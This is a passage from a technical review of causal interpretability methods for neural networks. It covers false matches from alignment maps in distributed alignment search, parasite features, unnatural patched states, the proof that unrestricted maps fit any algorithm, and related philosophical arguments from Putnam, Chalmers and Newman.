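Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that the training objective matters more than the method. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state at each place instead of maximising the intended answer, most of the excess disappeared. But comparing the sizes of effects can't detect every illusion. In the toy network, the illusory direction, h₃ and the whole state all have exactly the same effect. So Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that the whole state doesn't produce is an illusion or latent structure. *Parasite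 Features* takes a stricter view and treats the 2023 cases as one kind of false match in a broader class, in which the direction that supplies the difference need not be disconnected.

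## False matches from unrelated directions and unnatural states

Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". We add a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. But if we patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, copying the activation's component from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can turn "is" into "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

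Sutter, Yao and colleagues use this thought experiment to introduce *parasite features*. A variable in an algorithm has an input side, the rule that sets its value, and an output side, the effect of that value. A parasite feature takes its input side from a *discriminative direction*, along which the states for the two values form separate groups. It takes its output side from a *steering direction*, along which a large enough movement changes the output predictably. The alignment map joins the two directions, although the network doesn't use the first to control the second.

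The illusions of 2023 are a special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. In general, the discriminative direction may affect the output, as a gender direction does if the model uses it to choose between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may vary with the input, as a number direction does when a subject changes from singular to plural.

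### How a linear map joins two directions

Suppose d and s are orthogonal unit vectors. The states of two classes differ by 2 along d and not at all along s, and the output changes once a state moves by 3 along s. Let the base state be (−1, 0) and the source state be (1, 0), where the coordinates are along d and s.

Ordinary DAS reads and writes along the same direction. The effect is largest halfway between d and s, as with the 2023 illusions. There the patch reads a difference of √2 and moves the state along s by 1, so no rotation can produce the required shift.

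A general linear patch can read with w = 1.5d + s and write along v = s, which satisfies w·v = 1. The difference it reads is 3, so the patched state is (−1, 3) and the output changes. Exchanging between two inputs from the same class does nothing, because they differ by 0. Every exchange therefore gives the result that the false algorithm predicts. Reading with 5d + s instead would move the state by 10.

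The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives general conditions for this. The network needs a steering direction with a threshold on each side, past which the output is settled, and a discriminative direction that keeps the two classes apart by some minimum distance. The two directions can't be parallel. The amplification, which is 1.5 in the example, must be large enough that the smallest difference between the classes carries even the most distant state across the threshold, but small enough that no difference within a class carries any state across it. Such a value exists if each class is tightly bunched along the discriminative direction, compared with how far the states lie from the thresholds. Under these conditions, some invertible linear map makes the network pass the test, even if the two directions are unrelated.

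The conclusion also requires the network to agree with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, because replacing a state with itself changes nothing. The stated conditions don't guarantee that agreement.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. In the example, a rotation can move a state along s by at most half the difference between the classes along d, so that difference would have to be at least 6. How well rotations protect against false matches therefore depends on the scale of the coordinates. If we triple every state's d coordinate and adjust the next layer to compensate, a 45-degree rotation is enough to find the parasite.

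### Subject gender and verb number

In their first experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to find the gender-to-number variable in Pythia-1B, which handles both kinds of agreement correctly. Their patch exchanged part of the residual stream at the subject's last token. All the subjects were singular, but the patch had to make the model favour singular verbs when the source had a masculine subject and plural verbs when it had a feminine one. They trained the patch on 400 pairs of sentences, which took two minutes per layer on one graphics processor, and tested it on 50 other pairs.

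They scored each patch with a measure from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, that tracks how much a patch raises the odds of the intended verb form. As the wider class of linear maps was much more effective than rotations in Pythia, one might conclude that a researcher who uses only rotations is safe. The other two models they tried give less reason for confidence:

| Model | Best increase in odds, rotation | Best increase in odds, wider class |
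|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13-fold | 12-fold |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8-fold | 17-fold |

A careful researcher would have rejected this variable. Pythia continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" without any patching, so the algorithm fails on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues similarly call the example benign because nobody would propose such an algorithm.

They found another parasite in Llama-3.1-8B when the model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The patch learned to use the topic, entertainment or food, to control the judgement. On new sentences it raised the odds of the intended label 37-fold. Exchanges between two sentences on the same topic should have had no effect, but they changed the odds by a factor of about 4, so a test with enough such pairs could have raised suspicion.

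### The carry in two-digit addition

The second experiment is more worrying because it uses a variable that researchers had proposed. *MIB* hypothesised that language models add two-digit numbers as children do at school, by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and carrying a one if the first sum exceeds 9. If so, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, and copying the value of the carry variable from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

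Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but ordinary DAS reached only 65% accuracy in its best layer. Sutter and colleagues trained the wider class of maps on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested it on 1,000. These maps did much better than ordinary DAS, and did best at layer 20. On its own, this would suggest that they had found a carry variable that rotations had missed.

They then repeated the search at layer 20 for variables that make no sense. The carry now had to change the answer by some number n other than 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the search found a patch that worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer when the ones digits sum to more than 9. The experiment works like a control task, which tests whether a method can find something arbitrary. *CausalGym* adapted this check for causal methods. A search that succeeds just as easily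 with 7 as with 10 provides little evidence for a variable that adds 10, though it doesn't prove that the original match was false.

### Mapping the patched plane

Each of these patches exchanges one of two learned coordinates of the hidden state. To see what the exchange does, Sutter and colleagues mapped the plane the two coordinates span. For each point on the plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its state to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the unpatched prompts lie on it.

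In both experiments, the two classes of prompts formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The regions where the verb changed number, or the sum changed by 10, lay at the two ends of the other diagonal. Moving a prompt from one group to the other would not change its answer. The patch changes the answer because it exchanges one coordinate and keeps the other, which takes the state out of the region where the output stays the same. Likewise, exchanging both coordinates in the earlier example moves (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect.

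As a control, they mapped the plane for ordinary agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb's. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form, so moving from one group to the other changed the verb. The patch raised the odds of the intended verb about 74-fold.

Sutter and colleagues take the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign that the directions are unrelated, but a linear change of coordinates on the plane could turn it into almost any other angle. A better criterion, which doesn't depend on the coordinates, is whether the two groups lie on the same side of the output boundary. One can test this by exchanging both coordinates and checking whether the effect survives. The test still can't rule out two genuine copies of a variable that cancel each other out.

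The team also deleted the plane from Llama's hidden state at layer 20:

| Deleted from the hidden state | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the search | 98.8% |
| A random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the plane had held Llama's only record of the carry, deleting it should have made many sums wrong by 10. The small drop is more than twice the spread among random planes, so the plane may play some part, but the model doesn't depend on it.

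Deletion is weaker evidence than it seems because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for what is missing, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes how counterfactual tests in general fail when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. If Llama stored the carry in two places and could use either, deleting one would change nothing, and a researcher who tested them separately would dismiss both.

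None of this rules out a carry in some other form. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) patched the parts of Llama 3 8B that handle the ones digit in cases where the change should create a carry, and checked whether the tens digit also rose. It concludes that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that language models keep a continuous "carry potential" and round it down. For two-digit sums, this is the total of the ones digits divided by 10, so it is 1.1 for 27 + 64 and 0.9 for 18 + 11. If Llama also used this quantity to work out the ones digit of the answer, copying it from the second problem into the first would give 89 instead of the 81 that *MIB* expects. *MIB* would count that as a failure, even though the patch had transferred a variable the model uses.

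### Swaps that leave the natural states

A parasite feature can produce an ordinary hidden state. For example, if the hidden state for a sentence about one man is patched so that the model uses a plural verb, the patched state may lie where the states for sentences about several men normally lie. But many patches produce states that no input produces, which Grant and colleagues call *divergent representations*.

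Unnatural states are hard to avoid when swapping coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, and take the base (0, r) and the source (r, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate swaps always stay within a set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. A convex set, one without dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

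Sometimes an intervention on the algorithm combines values that no input can produce together. For example, copying the carry from 27 + 64 into 18 + 11 should give 39, in which the ones digits produce both a 9 and a carry. They would have to add up to 19, but two digits can't add up to more than 18. If a network represents both the ones digit of the sum and the carry, no input can put it in a state that combines a 9 with a carry.

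Grant and colleagues measured how far patched states depart from natural ones for three methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested adding the average difference between two conditions to a state, and replacing a state with its reconstruction by a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes states as sums of a few learned features. They also tested Boundless DAS on the price task from 2023. They compared clouds of natural and patched states by *earth mover's distance*, roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. All three methods produced distances above the baseline between natural states, including those that had been very successful at changing behaviour.

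Steering can take a model much further from its natural states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors that researchers add to hidden states to make a model perform a chosen task. In two models, these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in the state. Shortening them to natural size reduced their effects to 0.007 and 0.017, neither clearly different from zero. In one of the models, a full-length vector for a different task had a larger effect than the vector for the chosen task (0.665 against 0.544), so the effect there didn't depend on using the right direction.

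### Harmless and pernicious cases

An experiment can put a network in an unnatural state without being misleading. Moving a state within the null space of all later layers has no effect on the output, however large the move. Grant and colleagues describe a second harmless case, in which two variables usually rise and fall together but the next layer uses only the sign of the first. Suppose the first variable is 5 in the base and 1 in the source. Copying the 1 into the base may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the network behaves as before.

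They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Their example is a network with four inputs and three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each class B state to change its class to A.

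| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches appear to work, but the first does so only through u₃, which is zero for every natural state, so we can't learn from it how the network normally recognises class A.

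Grant and colleagues confirm this by moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural states of class A, after which the network no longer assigns it to class A. This check is less conclusive than it sounds because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two natural states, and no input produces it either.

Activating u₃ can also have delayed consequences. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. When the signal is weak, the network doesn't classify the patched state as C. When the signal is 1, it does, although it classifies none of the natural states as C. An experimenter who tested only the weak signal would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

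Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the experimenter claims. In a presentation of the work, Grant and colleagues contrast claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something with claiming to have found *the* pathway. The unit u₃ can push the network towards class A, so the patch supports the first claim about it but not the second. The dispute over "latent causal structure" depended on much the same distinction.

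### The counterfactual latent loss

To remedy this, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with a second objective. For each exchange, they average natural states that already have the variable values the patched state should have, and call the result a *counterfactual latent* (CL) vector. In the exchange that should turn 91 into 81, for example, a suitable state could come from 20 + 61, which has the same tens total and final digit but no carry.

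Let ẑ be the coordinates that the map assigns to a variable in the patched state, and z the same coordinates of the CL vector. The loss for that variable is

½|ẑ − z|² − ½cos(ẑ, z),

which is lowest when the two agree. Training minimises the ordinary DAS loss plus a chosen multiple of the sum of these losses over all variables.

They tested it on artificial hidden states with two meaningful coordinates, one with two possible values and the other with five, plus noise. A small network had learned to sort the states into the ten resulting classes. Training with the CL loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful coordinates from 0.043 to 0.024, while interchange intervention accuracy hardly changed (97.7% with the CL loss, 98.1% without it).

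In a harder test, they trained the map on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Maps trained with the CL loss transferred better. In a linear regression over 30 trained maps, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is only a correlation, and the maps came from three training methods that may have differed in other ways.

The method also reduced divergence for Boundless DAS on the price task. Few of the existing prompts had the required combinations of values, so the team generated a suitable prompt for each exchange. This works only when a prompt can have the required combination, and no prompt can have a 9 with a carry.

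The CL loss wouldn't have prevented the parasite in the example with d and s. The map reads 1.5d + s, which is 1.5 for both the patched state (−1, 3) and the natural source state (1, 0). The loss compares only these readings, so it doesn't penalize the patched state. The readings always match in this way because an exchange sets the variable's coordinates to the source's values. The patched state is unnatural because of how those values combine with the remaining coordinates, which the loss ignores when they belong to no variable. An earlier version of the loss compared whole states, so it would have penalized the difference between (−1, 3) and (1, 0).

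Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't specifically target pernicious divergence and that they have no reliable way to identify it. Their experiments show that patches can stay closer to natural states with little downside, at least in simple settings. They don't yet show that this removes the misleading patches.

### Does naturalness require a distance?

A natural state can be defined without geometry, as a state that some input produces. A change of coordinates moves natural and patched states together, so it can't affect whether a patched state is natural. But this definition is too strict to be useful. A language model's inputs are sequences of separate tokens, so its natural states are isolated points, and almost every partial exchange produces a state between them. Researchers want to know whether a patched state is *close* to the natural ones, which requires a measure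 of distance.

The usual measures of how far a patched state is from the natural states depend on the coordinates. In the example with d and s, the patched state (−1, 3) is 3 away from the nearest natural state. If we divide every state's s coordinate by 100 and multiply the next layer's weights for it by 100, the distance falls to 0.03, although the network and the patch do exactly what they did before. Earth mover's distance, as Grant and colleagues compute it, and the CL loss also depend on the coordinates. A causal method that uses either measure to decide which interventions to trust therefore still depends on geometry.

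*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) illustrates the practical difficulty. It reports that intervening on Gemma 3 produced states that had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, and it describes both measures as well within the natural range. However, 90% of natural pairs had cosine similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusually low. The narrow range also suggests that all the states share a large common component, which would make cosine similarity a poor way to detect changes in anything else.

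Their better argument is that the same interventions at the next token position moved the states by a similar amount but had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption and would hold under many changes of scale, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that exists at only one of the two positions.

Whitening the states first would remove the dependence on linear coordinates, but the distance would then depend on a dataset, as the inner product in DAS does. Whitening also divides movement along each direction by how much natural states vary along it, so even a tiny movement along a perfectly dormant direction would count as infinitely far. This would help catch illusions, but it would also happen with a direction that has no effect on anything, if natural states never vary along it.

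Grant and colleagues also recommend listing the units that become active only under intervention. This requires no distance measure, and in a ReLU layer the result is the same under every linear change of coordinates that the activation function permits. It would have caught u₃. Many language models use smoother activation functions, though, and their units are rarely completely inactive, so the researcher has to decide how much activity counts. The list would also miss a parasite whose steering direction is active on other natural inputs, unless the researcher made the comparison only with inputs of the same class.

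## The proof that unrestricted maps match any network to any algorithm

The false matches described so far relied on linear maps. But the definition of a distributed exchange allows any invertible function, and with no other restriction, a perfect match is nearly always available. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove this for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, under a few further assumptions. Each layer has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

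### Five assumptions

The proof assumes the following:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable, but lists of arbitrary real numbers aren't.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it, without a tie for first place.
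4. The network has enough room for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, in a layer that comes after those of the variables it depends on, and every layer needs a spare coordinate.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption looks the most doubtful, since ReLU can turn different states into the same one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through their equality networks, with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The third can fail in a language model whose final hidden state has too few dimensions to make every token the top choice, though earlier research suggests this is rare in practice. The fourth is easy for a large network to meet. The fifth matters very little,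 though it seems to exclude networks that get the answers wrong.

### A false match built by hand

The exclusive-or of two bits, XOR, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes it as (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), with OR and AND as intermediate variables. The following network does something simpler. Its hidden state is

h = (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂),

and its later layers output 1 if the first coordinate is more than 0.5 away from zero. It checks whether the bits differ and ignores the second coordinate.

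To match this network to the algorithm, we give each natural state two new coordinates, p for OR and q for AND. The whole-number part of each coordinate is its variable's value, and the decimal part identifies the input.

| Input | Hidden state | p (OR) | q (AND) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (−1, 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
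| 1, 1 | (0, 2) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and exchange AND. The base's label changes from (1.3, 1.3) to (1.3, 0.0), which means that OR is true and AND is false, so the algorithm predicts 1. No input has this label, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. We choose (5, 0), for which the network outputs 1. Exchanging OR instead gives (0.0, 1.3), which means that OR is false and AND is true. No pair of bits can produce this combination, but the algorithm still predicts 0. We let this label stand for (0, 5), for which the network outputs 0.

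There are 16 possible labels, and four of them belong to natural states. Of the other 12, seven need a state with output 1 and five need a state with output 0, and the plane has plenty of both. After assigning these states, we can complete the map by pairing up the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way. Every exchange then succeeds, including those that take OR and AND from two different sources, although the network never computes OR or AND.

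No linear map could do this. Under a linear map, exchanging OR and exchanging AND each change the base state, and the two changes add up to the difference between the source and base states. When the two inputs are (1, 1) and (0, 0), both states have 0 as their first coordinate, so the two changes to that coordinate must be equal and opposite. The output depends only on that coordinate's absolute value, so both exchanges give the same output, but in the algorithm one gives 0 and the other gives 1.

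### Why there is always enough room

The general proof builds such a map for each layer in turn. It first gives every natural state a different number in every coordinate, as the decimals did above. This is possible because the natural states are countable and a line contains uncountably many numbers. Each variable's value can then be read from its own coordinate, while the spare coordinate records the variables from earlier layers.

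Exchanges produce mixed labels, which are also countable. By the third assumption, each output has at least one hidden state that produces it by a clear margin. A network's output changes continuously with its hidden state, so the uncountably many states close enough to that one produce the same output. Removing the natural states still leaves uncountably many, so there are always states left to assign to mixed labels.

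The map in this construction need not be continuous or simple. Building it also requires knowing what the algorithm would output after every exchange, since that output determines where each mixed label goes. The map is therefore a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only needs to have states that lead to each output.

The construction also shows why the fifth assumption matters so little. If the base and source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing and the network produces its usual output, which may be wrong. Every exchange between different inputs produces a mixed label, which the map can send to a state with whatever output the algorithm predicts. A network that fails the task therefore differs from the algorithm only when an input is paired with itself. Such pairs are rare in a random sample of sentences or images, so even a network that has learned nothing could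 score close to 100%.

### Equality networks under three kinds of map

An existence proof does not show whether gradient descent can find the map, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn it. They trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, which the networks solved with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and only selects which ones to exchange, and the linear map is the rotation used in ordinary DAS. For the nonlinear map, they used a reversible neural network called a RevNet. A RevNet splits a state into two halves and adds to each a learned function of the other, so subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original state.

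With rotations, IIA for the two equality relations fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. This naturally suggested that the network had combined the relations by that layer. With the RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The network may still have combined the relations, because a powerful map can recover them from any layer that represents different inputs differently, whether or not the network still uses them. But inferring this from the drop in IIA requires assuming that networks store variables linearly.

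The team also tested networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In the first layer, the most complex RevNet still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps caught up as the networks trained.

A further experiment is more telling because the right answer was known. The task was to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

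One algorithm computes the two brackets and joins them with "or". Another checks whether x₃ equals x₄ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then joins these results with "and". The team trained one network to follow each algorithm, so that exchanging chosen neurons in the second layer produced the outputs that the algorithm predicted. With rotations, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly at that layer. It matched the other algorithm much less well, with an IIA of about 0.75 for the first network and 0.65 for the second. With the more powerful RevNet, this difference almost disappeared, so the test no longer showed which algorithm each network had been trained to follow.

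None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first of the four objects in the equality task and does the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with the RevNet. The team traced this failure to the RevNet's limited capacity, so it doesn't show that the nonlinear test can reject an algorithm. The RevNet could memorise 1,000 exchanges, reaching over 99% on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it reached no more than 55% even on those same exchanges.

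This variable may have been so hard to isolate because the network had placed inputs very close together when they differed only in ways that don't affect the answer, such as the identity of the first object. In the third layer, the closest states with different answers were a few hundred times further apart than the closest states with the same answer. A map has to stretch the tiny differences between same-answer states before it can exchange them. So in practice, what a map of limited capacity can find depends on the distances between states, even though the test itself is causal.

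### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many versions saved during training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the name task from the dispute over illusions, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once in the prompt. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name in the prompt. The team exchanged half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

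Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But a RevNet matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models when their weights were still random. After full training, the match got worse for the two small models. The team suspects that these models' hidden states crowded together late in training, which made it harder for the RevNet to extract the information it needed.

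The largest model learned to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A RevNet with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after this change, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

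The team repeated the experiment on versions of the largest model trained from five different random seeds. For one of them, the team found no match even with the RevNet, probably because the search itself went wrong.

A more important exception involves new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When the team tested with names that had not, the RevNet failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the fully trained model, it still matched perfectly on this stricter test, and rotations did reasonably well. So the RevNet's earlier perfect score on the random model probably depended on memorising facts about particular names.

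The team describes the map in its proof as extreme overfitting, because it uses complete information about the hidden states and what the later layers do with them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps did work on sentences outside their training data, and the team has no explanation for that. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect score has no meaning by itself when the map is unrestricted, but not that every match found with a nonlinear map is false.

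### The non-linear representation dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. But if every map is allowed, the researcher can find any variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers must balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled way to decide how much weight to give each.

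Research on probes ran into the same problem some years earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the hidden states, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. A causal method that learns its map from the results of exchanges has the same weakness, because the map can perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Causal methods were meant to avoid this weakness by testing how the network uses the information in its hidden states.

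The team leans towards thinking that Pythia stores the name variable linearly, because the score for rotations followed the model's performance. They admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can still produce false matches.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Even a very strict map can match a network to more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) allowed no rotations and matched variables only to groups of neurons. They borrowed *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters is compatible with the data. They asked whether the usual tests likewise leave only one explanation of a network, and used networks small enough to check every candidate.

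One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They tried only two algorithms on it and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They then worked in the opposite direction, searching for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and counting the ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

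For another XOR network they tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four matched perfectly. One is the formula used above, (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). Another is the same formula with the values of its intermediate variables flipped, which the same neurons can represent. The other two are related to each other in the same way, and both add a redundant step by computing XOR and then checking that at least one bit is 1. It would therefore be an exaggeration to call these four different algorithms. But the test couldn't determine whether the network performs the redundant step. It also couldn't determine which neurons represent which variable, since each formula had at least two perfect matches.

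When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 among networks that had any. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then has less unused capacity.

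These networks are tiny, and this is a weak test of them because two bits allow only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Showing that language models have as many rival explanations would take a separate argument. Still, 52 of the 56 formulas failed when variables were confined to groups of neurons, whereas under the theorem an unrestricted map would match the network to every formula it has room for.

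Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes accept this kind of ambiguity. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network may not mind having several explanations, but the ambiguity matters much more to someone who claims that one of them describes the network's real structure.

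### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers of mind made a version of this argument long before neural networks made it practical. Many held that having a mind means carrying out the right computation, so they had to say when a physical system carries one out. An early answer was that it does so when some mapping links its physical states to the computation's states, so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. John Searle made a similar point by claiming that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor, as Shagrir recounts in *computation implementation cognition*.

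Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can label its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If one then defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine should. The same method works for any other machine of this kind.

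Chalmers replied that an implementation has to support counterfactuals. The rock would have to go from state A to state B even if it had been in A for some other reason or its surroundings had been slightly different, and Putnam's construction doesn't ensure this. The rock also needs the right transitions for any states that the machine never enters during those seven minutes. Interchange interventions are based on the same idea.

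But Chalmers also found that counterfactuals alone don't solve the problem. Suppose a system has an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position it is put. The system then implements every machine with the same input-output behaviour, and satisfies the counterfactuals each one requires. For example, if a device that always outputs zero is given a dial and a recorder for its inputs, it implements a machine that works out whether each input is a prime number and still outputs zero. Chalmers called this counterintuitive, but added that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

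The 2025 theorem relies on almost the same features of a system. It assumes that different inputs produce different hidden states, so the network has an input memory. The network's unused hidden states serve as the dial's other positions, since they can stand for combinations that never arise on ordinary inputs. Both results also require the system to already have the right input-output behaviour, so neither applies to rocks.

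Chalmers responded to the triviality arguments by requiring the machine's state to be a list of parts that can vary independently, with each part corresponding to a distinct region of the physical system. Geiger and colleagues call this response compelling, and their definition of constructive abstraction similarly gives each variable its own set of units. The hand-built XOR match meets Chalmers's first requirement, because one can exchange OR and AND separately, but fails the second, because p and q each depend on both hidden units. If each variable must have a whole unit to itself, neither way of assigning the two variables to the two units works.

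So the division into regions blocks the false match. It is hard to require this division in neural networks, because they often spread a variable over many neurons, which is why alignment maps are used at all. A map that can mix neurons in any way removes the protection that Chalmers's answer relied on. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious, reports similar arguments that a mapping can reproduce even a full set of counterfactuals if the system's states can be defined freely by joining them with "or".

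*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) disputes the appeal to counterfactuals in a rejoinder to Chalmers. Chalmers also discusses an earlier worry of Tim Maudlin's, that disconnecting a part of the brain that happens to be idle shouldn't change what a person is experiencing. That worry is specific to consciousness, whereas how a network would respond to a change is itself a counterfactual question.

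### Newman's objection and the word "causal"

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman had already made the point underlying Putnam's argument about computation, but he made it about structure in general. He was objecting to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone says that some relation orders five people from first to fifth. This is true of any five people, since one could list them alphabetically or draw their names from a hat.

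The same reasoning works for every structure. Let S be a relation on a collection of objects, and let f pair those objects one-to-one with the things in the world. Let R be the relation that holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when S holds between a and b. R then has the same structure as S. If any relation counts, to claim that the world has this structure is to claim only that it contains the right number of things.

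The usual reply is that only some relations count, and causal relations are the obvious candidates. This works well if the things being related are fixed beforehand. In the XOR network, setting the first hidden unit to 5 makes the output 1, while setting the second to 5 doesn't change the output. Defining a new relation can't alter these results, so the claim that the first unit affects the output and the second doesn't is a real claim about the network.

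An unrestricted alignment map changes what the causal relations relate, but not the relations themselves. Each patched run in the hand-built example is a real causal fact, since the network does output 1 in the state (5, 0). But to claim that the network implements the algorithm is only to claim that *some* variables, defined by *some* invertible function, stand in the algorithm's causal relations. The proof makes this true in the same way as Newman's argument, by starting from the desired structure and pairing its elements with hidden states.

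Of the five assumptions, the first four mostly ensure that there are few enough inputs, and enough states and coordinates, for the pairing to work. Only the fifth concerns what the network does on ordinary inputs, and it covers only the network's answers. So if a network has enough states, establishing that it implements an algorithm under a free map shows only that it gives the right answers. Putnam similarly concluded that the theory identifying mental states with computational ones would reduce to a theory about behaviour.

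Calling the relations causal therefore doesn't escape Newman's objection if the variables can be chosen freely. It does escape the objection for whole hidden states, because whether replacing one state with another changes the output from 0 to 1 doesn't depend on how the states are labeled. The causal account can therefore treat these relations as the network's own. Claims about parts of a state, such as the claim that one part holds the AND of two bits, require a reason to prefer one way of dividing the state over another.

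## Grounds for restricting the alignment map

### Linearity

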